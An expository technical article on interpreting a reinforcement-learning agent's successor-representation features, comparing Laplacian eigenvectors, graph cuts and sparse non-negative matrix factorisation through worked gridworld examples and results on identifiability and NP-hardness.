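# Reading a reinforcement-learning agent's state features with sparse and non-negative factorisation

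## Predictive features of an agent's states, and why they are hard to read

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents hold predictive features, which are numbers attached to a state that summarise which states or observations the agent expects to meet later. For example, an agent moving through a building might hold, for its current location, a list of how often it expects to pass through every other location soon. Such lists serve as a map, and the agent can use them to work out what a new reward is worth with little computation.

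These features are hard to read because a single feature usually takes non-zero values all over the environment, positive in some places and negative in others. A reader can therefore learn little from one value about where the agent is or what it expects. One remedy is to factor the features, which means approximating a large table of predictions by the product of two smaller tables. Sparse factorisation keeps most entries at zero, and non-negative factorisation forbids negative entries. In a building, the resulting parts sometimes match rooms or doorways. The main question about the method is how far that match reflects the agent's own map and how far it reflects the choices of the person doing the factoring.

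### Four rooms and a table of expected visits

Researchers in this field often use a toy environment called the four-room gridworld, a square floor plan divided by walls into four rooms, with a doorway between each pair of adjoining rooms. Every open cell is a state. In each state the agent has four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest policy, the uniform random walk, gives all four actions the same probability. The reward is a number that the environment returns at each step, say 1 on a goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected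 discounted sum of rewards from s onwards if the agent keeps to its policy.

The floor plan and the policy together fix a transition matrix P, whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that an agent in s will stand in s′ one step later. The matrix P² gives the same probabilities for two steps, P³ for three, and so on. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed adding them all up with a discount, and the result is the successor representation, or SR:

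M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, counting the starting moment. Some papers, such as the review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), start counting one step later, so their formula is P(I − γP)⁻¹. Each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose each room is a single state, γ is 0.9, and at every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the two adjoining rooms with probability 0.1. For an agent in the north-west room, M then holds 4.83 visits to that room, 1.96 to each adjoining room and 1.26 to the room diagonally opposite. The values fall as travel time increases, and on a full grid they reflect the walls. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto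 and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points, where a cell just behind a wall is close in a straight line but counts as further away than a distant cell in the open.

An agent need not know P in order to learn M. After each step from s to s′ it can adjust its current estimate M̂ for every state j:

M̂(s, j) ← M̂(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γM̂(s′, j) − M̂(s, j) ]

Here 1{s = j} equals 1 if s is the state j and 0 otherwise, and η is a small learning rate. The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the visits to j that uses one more observed step, and the rule moves the old estimate a little towards it. This is temporal-difference learning, which agents also use to learn values, applied to visits instead of rewards.

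The use of M is that it separates where the agent goes from what it gets there. If r is the list of rewards, one for each state, then

V = Mr

In the shrunken example, a reward of 1 per step in the south-east room gives that room a value of 4.83, its two neighbours 1.96 each and the north-west room 1.26. If the reward moves to the north-east room, the agent can get the new values immediately by reading a different column of the same M. This works only while the policy stays fixed, because changing the policy changes P, which makes the old M out of date.

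### Successor features in deep agents

M has one entry for every pair of states, so a grid of 100 cells needs 10,000 numbers, and a video game has far too many screens for a table. Successor features extend the idea to such cases. Let φ(s) be a short list of features of the state s. The successor features ψ(s) are the expected discounted sum of φ over s and the states that follow; in matrix form, Ψ = MΦ. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest, the successor features are the SR. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, then the value is ψ·w, and a new reward requires only new weights w.

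In a deep agent, a neural network has to learn both φ and ψ from raw pixels. Training the network simply to minimise the error in the learning rule above fails, because the network can bring that error to zero without distinguishing between states. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. If the network outputs the same vector c₁ for the features of every state and the same vector c₂ for the successor features, with c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂, the error is exactly zero.

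The features therefore need another constraint to make them carry information. *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016), the first work to approximate the SR with a neural network, trained the network to reconstruct its input image from φ. Others have pretrained the features or added a penalty that pushes them to be orthogonal. Chua and colleagues trained ψ·w to predict the agent's return and fitted w to the observed rewards. Because rewards differ from state to state, constant features no longer give a low error. Their agent matched or beat the earlier methods in two- and three-dimensional mazes and in simulated robot control, and they found that the reconstruction and orthogonality terms can slow learning.

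None of these objectives requires an individual feature to mean anything, and the equation for values does not determine the features uniquely. If φ is replaced by Aφ, ψ by Aψ and w by (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix A, every predicted reward and every value stays the same, but each feature becomes a linear combination of the old ones. An agent's features can therefore jointly encode which room it is in without any single feature representing a room.

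### Eigenvectors of the map

The standard way to compress M is older than deep reinforcement learning and easier to analyse. It keeps the leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector of P is a profile e over the states that one step of the random walk merely rescales, so that Pe = λe. It follows from the formula for M that

Me = e / (1 − γλ)

so M has the same eigenvectors as P. So does the matrix I − P, known as the graph Laplacian of the random walk, with eigenvalues 1 − λ. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in M are those with the smallest in the Laplacian. (A common variant, the normalised Laplacian, has the same eigenvectors up to a rescaling of each state, as Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) set out in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*.) Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, proposed these vectors as building blocks for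 any value function on a given state space, and the name proto-value functions has stuck.

An eigenvector with a small Laplacian eigenvalue is smooth, meaning that it changes little between neighbouring states. Value functions tend to be smooth too, because a state's value depends on its neighbours' values, so a few smooth eigenvectors can approximate them well. The first eigenvector is constant over the whole environment and carries no information, so most methods discard it. Later eigenvectors oscillate more and more. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) shows that when these are left out, the resulting error in the values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error in the reward.

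Computing the Laplacian's eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so current methods train a network to output a state's coordinates on the first few, as *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Earlier training objectives could return rotated mixtures of the eigenvectors. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (2023) introduced an objective that breaks this rotational symmetry and recovers the eigenvectors themselves and their eigenvalues.

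Eigenvectors work very well as features for computing values. Each successor feature is then the feature itself times 1/(1 − γλ), so only the reward weights are left to learn. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent built on this fact. (Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain whose firing resembles these eigenvectors.) The agent was tested on a grid with 84 open cells, where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. It kept a near-maximal return through every switch, while a standard deep agent and the agent of Chua and colleagues lost most of theirs each time. The comparison is not quite fair, since the eigenvector agent could identify its cell and the other two had to work from images, but it does show that these features work well for the agent.

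Reading them is another matter. The shrunken four-room world has four eigenvectors, and they are small enough to write out in full.

| Room | All rooms | North against south | West against east | Diagonal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North-east | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| South-east | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| South-west | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Eigenvalue in M | 10 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.17 |

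No single column identifies a room. To identify the north-west room, one has to add all four columns and divide by four, so that the values for the other rooms cancel. The second and third columns also share an eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector. For instance, half their sum is 1 in the north-west, −1 in the south-east and 0 in the other two rooms. Each column could also have all its signs reversed, since −e satisfies the same equation as e.

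The mixed signs and wide spread in the toy example follow from the properties of eigenvectors. On a gridworld the random walk has a symmetric P, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular, or can be chosen to be when they share an eigenvalue. The constant vector is one of them, so the entries of every other eigenvector must sum to zero, which requires both positive and negative entries. The eigenvectors spread over space because the equation Pe = λe ties the entry at each cell to the average over the cells the agent may reach next. Suppose a profile were positive in one room and zero everywhere else. At the first zero cell outside the doorway, that average would be positive, but the equation requires it to be zero, so the profile cannot be an eigenvector. In Fourier terms, Mahadevan and Maggioni describe the eigenvectors as localised in frequency, but with support that is in general the whole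 graph. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, likewise criticise the components of current spectral methods as "globally supported and sign-indefinite".

Features that each cover one room can generalise as well as global features, by a measure defined in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022). The measure, called the effective dimension, governs how many sampled states an agent needs in order to estimate values well. For k independent features it lies between k, the best case, and the number of states, the worst. It depends only on the set of all weighted sums that the features can form. A feature that covers many states lets the agent learn about all of them from a visit to one, whereas a feature that is non-zero in a single cell gives the worst case. Four features that each mark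 one of four equally large rooms have an effective dimension of exactly 4, the lowest that four features can have.

Global features even do worse on some tasks. In *Value Function Approximation with Diffusion Wavelets and Laplacian Eigenfunctions*, Mahadevan and Maggioni compared the eigenvectors with diffusion wavelets, which cover small patches at fine scales and wide areas at coarse ones. On a two-room grid of 630 states, they approximated a value function with a sharp peak near the goal and a flat stretch elsewhere. The eigenvectors left ripples across the flat part, and the wavelets fitted it far better. But wavelets are still hard to read as features because they oscillate between positive and negative values within each patch.

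### Options, and cutting the map at doorways

Researchers found uses for the eigenvectors that did not require anyone to interpret them, the best known of which is to define options. An option is a course of action lasting several steps, such as "walk to the door", with its own policy, a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, derived options from the eigenvectors and called them eigenoptions. Each eigenvector e defines an internal reward e(s′) − e(s) for a step from s to s′, so the agent earns reward by moving to states where e is larger. The option stops where no further gain is possible. Because the sign of e is arbitrary, they used both e and −e, so each eigenvector yields two options that lead to opposite ends of the environment.

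In the four-room grid, the first eigenoptions lead to the far corners, and the fifth is the first to stop at a doorway. Machado and his co-authors argued that this helps exploration. They measured the average number of steps a randomly acting agent needs to get from one random state to another. Adding the first few eigenoptions increased this number, but adding a larger set greatly reduced it. Options that led only to doorways also increased it, because the agent kept moving between rooms and seldom explored inside them. Later work has learned eigenoptions from approximate eigenvectors in continuous control, three-dimensional navigation and Atari games, according to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025).

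An eigenoption uses the peaks and troughs of a profile, whatever the rest of the profile means. In the Atari experiments in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, for example, the agent learned its successor features from pixels. To find out what an eigenvector stood for, Machado and colleagues ran the corresponding option and plotted where the game character ended up. In three of the four games, some options took the character to corners and other relevant places. The plots show where the behaviour leads, but they are only indirect evidence of what the feature encodes.

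A second line of work looked for bottleneck states, such as doorways, which most paths between two regions must pass through. Bottlenecks make natural subgoals for planning. The eigenvectors mark them awkwardly, with values near zero, even though a doorway is the easiest place in a building to name. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2014) showed that, in a multi-room enclosure, the first informative eigenvector has one sign in the left half and the other in the right, and changes steeply through zero at the doorway between them. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), a study of human planning, accordingly identifies bottlenecks as the states whose entries are closest to zero.

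Graph cuts turn the zero crossing into an explicit boundary. The normalised-cuts algorithm treats the states as a network and splits it where the connections between the two sides are weak relative to those within them. In practice, it splits the states at a threshold on that same eigenvector. Stachenfeld and colleagues applied the algorithm again to each half and recovered all four rooms.

Kulkarni and colleagues were the first to try this on features that a deep network had learned. They let an agent move at random until its successor features had settled, then collected the features of many states and scored how similar each pair was. They cut the resulting graph of states into regions, counted how often each state lay on a boundary, and kept the most frequent ones as subgoals. In a grid maze the cuts gave sensible regions, and in a four-room map built in the game *Doom* the subgoals were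 mostly at the entrances to the rooms. They called the candidate subgoals "often quite noisy", which they attributed to the random policy, and they wanted a method that would find the number of subgoals by itself.

In recent work too, the analyst still chooses the number of regions. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a similar spectral method to group the states of a gridworld into four regions, a number set in advance.

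A cut gives each state a readable label, such as "region 2", but leaves the features as mixed as before. The labels assign every state wholly to one side of the cut, even doorway cells that belong to both. They also discard the magnitudes, so nobody can rebuild the agent's predictions from the labels.

### What a readable feature would have to be

For a person to read a feature directly, it would need to be localised, meaning near zero outside one region, so that a high value indicates where the agent is. It would also need a single sign. When features are signed, a zero may mean that a feature has nothing to do with a state or that positive and negative contributions cancelled there, and a reader can tell which only by checking the other features. Non-negative contributions can only add up, so a part that is present at a state stays visible. The SR permits non-negative features because its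 entries are expected numbers of visits, which cannot be negative; the minus signs in the table above come from the eigenvectors.

An analyst can build locality and non-negativity into a factoring method, but whether a feature corresponds to something a person can name depends on the data. A localised, non-negative profile might cover the north-west room, or it might cover half of that room and a strip of the next, and both would satisfy the method's constraints. Someone has to lay the profile over the floor plan to check what it covers.

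## Non-negative matrix factorisation, with a five-state example

Applied to the successor representation M, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables Φ and H such that

M ≈ ΦH, with Φ ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

where "≥ 0" applies to every entry. If the environment has n states, Φ has n rows and K columns, and H has K rows and n columns. The rank K is the number of factors, and the analyst chooses it. Each column of Φ is a factor, and its entry Φ(s, k) gives the strength with which state s belongs to part k. Row k of H lists the future visits that come with part k. For a single pair of states the formula reads

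M(s, s′) ≈ Φ(s, 1)H(1, s′) + … + Φ(s, K)H(K, s′)

so the expected visits from s to s′ are a sum of K contributions, none of which can cancel another.

### Why parts that can only add tend to be local

Paatero and Tapper introduced NMF in 1994, as Gillis recounts in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014). It became popular after Lee and Seung used it on 2,429 small photographs of faces in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999). NMF turned the photographs into 49 patches, many of which look like a nose, a mouth or an eye, whereas principal component analysis turned them into 49 distorted whole faces with positive and negative pixels.

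This happens because no part can subtract what another adds. If one part contained both a nose and a moustache, every clean-shaven face built from it would get a moustache, so the fit improves when the moustache is a separate part. An eigenvector method doesn't need this separation, because a later component can subtract the moustache. And since the same 49 parts are used to build thousands of faces, each part tends to contain pixels that are bright together in many photographs.

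Zeros in the data also produce zeros in the factors. If the agent can never get from s to s′, the sum above must be zero, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is. So for each part, either s does not belong to it or the part involves no visits to s′. Gillis gives a further reason for zeros, which holds even when the data have none. Once a search for the best factors has properly converged, each entry of Φ and H is either exactly zero or at a value where a small change would not reduce the error. Many entries usually end up at zero because the error would fall only if they went negative.

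Non-negative matrix factorisation tends to learn local features, but not always. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer repeated the experiment on a second collection of faces and got global features. He and others attribute the difference mainly to how well the photographs were aligned.

### Two rooms and a door

A world with five states is small enough to do everything by hand. States 1 and 2 form room A, state 3 is the door, and states 4 and 5 form room B. The agent moves in two stages. It first picks a room, which is the room it is in or, at the door, either room with probability ½. It then picks its next state from that room's list, which gives 0.4 to each of the room's two states and 0.2 to the door. As matrices (the letters A and B on their own stand for matrices, and for rooms only after the word "room"), this is P = AB, with

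A = rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1), (0, 1)

B = rows (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4)

The first eigenvector of P is constant. The second, with eigenvalue 0.8, is (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), which equals the first column of A minus the second. This is the five-state version of the eigenvector that changes sign at a doorway. It represents the rooms as a difference, room A minus room B, while the columns of A represent them separately, with the door half in each.

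To get M, the powers of P have to be added up. Since P² = A(BA)B, P³ = A(BA)²B and so on, every term after the first starts with A and ends with B, so

M − I = ACB, where C = γ(I − γBA)⁻¹

The small matrix BA gives the probabilities of staying in the same room (0.9) and changing rooms (0.1). With γ = 0.9, C has 6.107 on its diagonal and 2.893 off it. This gives the full table of expected visits below.

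| Start | State 1 | State 2 | Door (3) | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3.44 | 2.44 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| State 2 | 2.44 | 3.44 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Door (3) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| State 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 3.44 | 2.44 |
| State 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 3.44 |

P has zeros between the rooms, but the successor representation (SR), M, has none, because over a long enough walk the agent is expected to visit every state. The argument from zeros in the data therefore doesn't help in analysing M, even though the rooms are distinct.

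Subtracting I removes the visit at the starting moment, leaving γ times the version of the SR that starts counting one step later. Two factors can reproduce M − I exactly because it has rank 2, whereas M has rank 5. M is invertible in every finite environment, so, as *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) notes, a factored form of M is never exact unless K is at least the number of states.

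In the example the difference is small. The best approximation of M with two factors has entries of 2.89 within a room, 2.00 in the door's row and column, and 1.11 between rooms, and Φ = A reproduces it exactly. Its squared error is 3, while the squared entries of M sum to 115.8. The approximation loses the distinction between states in the same room. If the reward were 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, their true values would be 1 and −1, but the approximation would give 0 for both. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved a stronger result for agents that learn a factored M and use it to choose actions. With too few features, some rewards make the error in these agents' predicted best values arbitrarily large.

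### How an algorithm finds the factors

Finding Φ and H together is a hard search, but with one of them fixed, finding the other is an easy least-squares problem with a single best error. Nearly all algorithms therefore alternate between the two. The best known are the multiplicative updates of Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. For a table X and the squared error, the sum of (X − ΦH)² over all entries, they are

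H ← H ∘ (ΦᵀX) / (ΦᵀΦH)

Φ ← Φ ∘ (XHᵀ) / (ΦHHᵀ)

where ∘ and / work entry by entry. Each entry grows if the current product ΦH is too small where that entry contributes, and shrinks if it is too large. A non-negative number times a non-negative ratio stays non-negative, so the constraint takes care of itself. The rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the subtraction disappears. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises. They constructed a simpler curve that lies above the error and touches it at the current point; the update moves to the lowest point of that curve, where the error cannot be higher than before.

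Take X = M − I and start with memberships of (2, 1) for states 1 and 2, (1.5, 1.5) for the door and (1, 2) for states 4 and 5, with every entry of H at 1. Every entry of ΦH is then 3, and the squared error is 42.6. One update changes the first row of H to (0.66, 0.66, 0.60, 0.54, 0.54) and the second row to its mirror image, which reduces the error to 5.5. Updating Φ next reduces it only to 5.4. These rules typically make quick progress at first and then slow down. In Gillis's comparison on face and document data, hierarchical alternating least squares, which solves exactly for one column at a time, reached lower errors in the same time.

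The starting point matters because all these methods search only locally. If the two factors begin identical, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In the example, the algorithm would then return one part twice, and the error could not fall below 6.6. Random starting values avoid this. Another common start takes the leading singular vectors of X (here, the same as its eigenvectors) and keeps the larger of each vector's positive and negative parts. For "room A minus room B" the two parts are equally large, so the start would be an even profile over the whole building plus one of the two rooms, without the door. Multiplicative updates leave zero entries at zero, so they could never add the door to that room or reach an exact factorisation. Gillis describes a simple repair that resets such entries to a small positive number when increasing them would reduce the error.

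The analyst also chooses the error measure. Squared error suits noise of the same size in every entry. Lee and Seung gave a second pair of updates for a divergence that suits counts, the sum over all entries of X log(X/Y) − X + Y, with Y = ΦH. A miss of 0.1 adds the same squared error on any entry of M. It adds about three times as much divergence on the 1.16 visits to a state in the other room as on the 3.44 visits to the starting state, so the divergence gives more weight to rare, distant visits.

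### Several exact readings of one table

Suppose the algorithm works perfectly and finds factors with no error at all. The formula M − I = ACB already contains two such answers, since C can go with either neighbour:

Φ = A with H = CB, or Φ = AC with H = B

Neither factorisation has a negative entry. In the first, state 1 has the code (1, 0), so it belongs only to room A. In the second, its code is (6.11, 2.89), so it belongs to both rooms, in a ratio of about two to one. Both codes have sensible interpretations. The first gives the room the agent is in now. The second gives the discounted number of future moves the agent expects to draw from each room's list, and these numbers sum to 9 for every state. But an analyst who saw only one of the factorisations could reach quite different conclusions about how sharply the agent's map divides the building, depending on which one they saw.

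Infinitely many answers lie between Φ = AC and Φ = A. If each row of M − I is divided by 9, so that it sums to 1, the row for state 1 is a mixture of 68% of the first row of B and 32% of the second. The door's row is an equal mixture of the two, and rooms A and B mirror each other. All five rows lie on a line segment with the two rows of B at its ends, and beyond those ends some entries would be negative. The two rows of H can be any two points on this segment that have all five rows between them. They are at the ends of the segment when Φ = AC, and as close together as this condition allows when Φ = A.

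The table constrains the factors less as the discount factor γ rises and the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.5, the row for state 1 is 92% room A, so the factors can vary little. With γ = 0.99 it is 52%, and the rows of the two rooms almost coincide. The rows of P include both rows of B, so the only non-negative factors of P with K = 2 are A and B, up to order and scale. For M − I, the factors become unique, with Φ = A, if we assume that every part has an anchor state, a state that belongs only to that part. This is one of several conditions that make factors identifiable.

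Yu and Lengyel report a related problem in a four-room grid, where states in the same room have nearly the same predictions under the ordinary SR. They call NMF ill-posed there because it returns trivial, overlapping factors. The five-state example is an extreme case because states 1 and 2 have identical rows in M − I. Two factors already fit the table exactly, so a third could not improve the fit and could split a room in any way.

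Requiring the factorisation to be symmetric does not make it unique either. Since M − I is symmetric, an analyst might look for a single non-negative matrix W with M − I = WWᵀ. *Similarity-based Representation Factorization for Understanding Representations in Minds, Brains and Machines* (Mahner and Hebart, 2025) uses a slightly relaxed form of this to find readable dimensions in tables of similarity judgements. In the example, one solution codes room A as (1.52, 0.38) and room B as (0.38, 1.52). Another codes room A as (1.56, 0) and room B as (0.74, 1.38). The second solution suggests that room A has only one feature and room B mixes two, although the rooms are exact mirror images.

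If ΦH is a factorisation, so is (ΦT)(T⁻¹H) for any invertible K × K matrix T, provided that both new factors are non-negative. A T that only reorders or rescales the parts always qualifies and is harmless. In the example, T = C also qualifies. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, constructed a case with exactly two factorisations, apart from reordering and rescaling. It is equivalent to drawing a triangle inside a square so that it covers four given points, where only two triangles work, one pointing left and one pointing right. For larger tables, *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) shows that the set of factorisations can be arbitrarily complicated.

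### Why behaviour cannot single out a basis

If an agent computes its values as Φw, one whose map has the code (1, 0) need not act differently from one with (6.11, 2.89), so watching the agent may not show which code it has. Replacing the features with ΦT and the weights with T⁻¹w leaves the values unchanged, as it does for a deep agent with successor features. T need not keep the features non-negative for the values to stay the same.

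Suppose each state in room B pays a reward of 1. The table compares the two non-negative codes with the two eigenvectors.

| Features Φ | Code of state 1 | Code of the door | Code of state 5 | Weights w | Value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (2.31, 4.89) | 2.31 |
| AC | (6.11, 2.89) | (4.5, 4.5) | (2.89, 6.11) | (0, 0.8) | 2.31 |
| Eigenvectors | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (3.6, −1.29) | 2.31 |

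The values also agree for every other state and every other reward (for states in room B, one adds the reward at the starting moment, which M − I leaves out). An agent that picks actions by comparing values would make the same choices with any of the three. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this geometrically. The best approximation of a value function is its projection onto the space of all weighted sums of the features, and that space is the same for Φ and ΦT.

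This argument applies to an agent that has finished learning w. While the agent is still learning by gradient descent, the basis can affect its speed, so learning curves might give some information about the basis. Agents that learn a factored M directly have the same freedom of basis. The forward-backward method trains two networks whose outputs multiply to give M. Developers add a loss that pushes one set of features to be orthonormal, according to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This fixes the scale, but a rotation of the features satisfies the loss equally well. We therefore need evidence from inside the agent to decide which basis it uses, if it uses any one in particular.

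### Asking for sparsity

Of the two readings of the five-state world, most people would prefer Φ = A, because its columns are zero outside one room and the door. Analysts can build this preference into the method. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) describes two common ways of doing so. One adds a penalty to the error, often the L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The other, due to Hoyer, forces each column to a sparseness that the analyst sets in advance. Hoyer's measure for a column x with n entries is

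sparseness(x) = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute entries and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. Researchers still use it, partly because rescaling x leaves it unchanged, though *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that it arguably measures skewness more than sparsity.

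The columns of A score 0.46 and those of AC score 0.09, so A is the better choice if the columns of Φ should be sparse. But the rows of H score 0.09 for CB, which goes with A, and 0.46 for B, which goes with AC. The analyst therefore has to choose between a sparse Φ and a sparse H, and the choice changes the reading of state 1. Hoyer points out that no general rule can settle which factor should be sparse, because transposing the data swaps their roles, so he leaves the choice to the experimenter. In his face experiments, setting the sparseness of the parts to 0.8 gave local features, while setting the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.8 gave whole faces from the same photographs. On the second collection, where plain NMF had found only global features, raising the sparseness of the parts made them local.

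Making Φ smaller and H larger always reduces the L1 penalty, so the analyst has to fix the scale of H. If each row of H must sum to 1, the entries of Φ in the five-state example sum to 45 for both readings, so the penalty is the same for each. If each row of H must instead have an L2 norm of 1, the sums are 21.1 for A and 27.0 for AC, so A has the lower penalty. Whether state 1 belongs to one room or two therefore depends on a scaling convention that few readers would notice in a methods section. Some developers add such a penalty to the agent's own training, which raises the same questions.

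### Choosing the number of parts

Gillis lists three usual ways of choosing K: trying several values and keeping the most useful, looking for a drop in the singular values, and asking someone who knows the subject. Looking for a drop works well for M, whose singular values are 10, 3.57, 1, 1 and 1. The drop after 3.57 suggests two parts, though real tables seldom have so clear a drop. Mahner and Hebart fixed K at 4 when they factored people's similarity judgements. When they tested their method on synthetic data, they gave it the true number of parts, which made the test easier than analysing an agent whose number of parts is unknown. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Low-Nonnegative-Rank Approximation for State Aggregation of Markov Chains*, adjust K during the search, adding a column when the fit stops improving and merging redundant columns. On synthetic transition tables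 without sampling noise, their algorithm stopped at the true number.

Reducing the error cannot be the only criterion, since more parts never make the best fit worse. When K equals the number of states, there is always an exact answer:

Φ = I and H = M

Each state is its own part. The error is zero, no entry is negative, every factor is confined to a single state, and every column of Φ has a Hoyer sparseness of 1. This factorisation exists for every environment and every policy, so it gives no information about rooms or doors, even though it perfectly meets all the criteria so far. Structure can appear only when K is small enough that states have to share parts. Even then, the choice of K affects the parts, because the method will return eight parts if an analyst asks for eight, even in a building with four rooms.

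### Non-negative rank, and why exact answers are expensive

The non-negative rank of a table is the smallest K for which an exact non-negative factorisation exists. It is never below the ordinary rank, which is the smallest K for an exact factorisation when negative entries are allowed. The two are equal when the ordinary rank is 1 or 2, as it is for M − I in the five-state world. When the ordinary rank is 3 or more, the non-negative rank can be larger.

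A corridor of four cells shows that the non-negative rank can exceed the ordinary rank. The agent steps left or right with probability ½ each, and at either end a step into the wall leaves it where it was. The rows of the transition matrix P are ½ times (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the ordinary rank is 3. To find the non-negative rank, consider four possible moves: staying in cell 1, going from 2 to 3, going from 3 to 2, and staying in cell 4. If a single part accounted for the first two, it would include cells 1 and 2 as starting points and cells 1 and 3 as destinations. It would then also predict a move from 1 to 3, which is impossible, and no other part could subtract it. The same happens with every other pair, so each of the four moves needs its own part, and the non-negative rank is 4. Three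 signed features can therefore reproduce P exactly, but non-negative parts give no compression unless the analyst accepts some error.

Apart from the order of its rows and the factor ½, this table is due to Cohen and Rothblum. *Lower bounds on nonnegative rank via nonnegative nuclear norms* (2012) relates their table to the geometry of a square. An exact factorisation of a rank-3 table into three parts corresponds to a triangle that contains all the data points but stays within an outer boundary. For the corridor, the data points are the corners of a square and the boundary is the same square, so no triangle fits. With rank 2, the triangle becomes a line segment, and one always fits. The gap between ordinary and non-negative rank can grow without limit. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes tables of squared distances between m points on a line, which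 have ordinary rank at most 3, while their non-negative rank grows at least as fast as the logarithm of m.

Fitting such shapes also makes exact NMF hard to compute. Vavasis proved it NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. His proof uses a copy of the square with two triangles as a switch for each true-or-false variable in a logic puzzle, and an exact factorisation exists only if some setting of the switches solves the puzzle. For fixed K, *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the table, but the exponent is so large that the algorithm hardly helps in practice. *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) estimates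 that it would take about 2 × 10²² operations for a 5 × 5 table with K = 4.

Analysts of an agent usually want the best approximation rather than an exact answer, and finding it is hard even with two parts. Vandaele (2026) proved this in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* by constructing tables whose smallest possible error determines the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, which is itself NP-hard to find. An AI-generated proof that Colbrook posted in September 2026 had also shown that the two-part problem is NP-hard. The problem is easy when the best signed approximation with two features has no negative entries, because it is then also the best non-negative one. M in the five-state world is such a case. For most larger tables, an analyst runs a local search from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest error,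 without knowing whether a better one exists.

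## Factoring the solutions to many tasks: regions that match rooms

An analyst can factor not only the successor representation (SR) but also a table of solutions to many tasks in one environment. Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, applied mixture models, a statistical method for grouping data, to the optimal value functions of several tasks to divide the environment into fragments. Earle, Saxe and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to a table of task solutions and got parts that match rooms. They worked with a class of problems whose solutions are never negative and can be added together.

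### Problems whose solutions add up

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the solutions to separate tasks don't add. Suppose an agent stands between two exits and can leave by only one. If just one exit gives a reward of 1, the agent's best value is 1. If both do, its best value is still 1, not 2. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this to the maximum over actions, which is not a linear operation. They avoid it by using linearly solvable decision problems, which Todorov had introduced ten years earlier.

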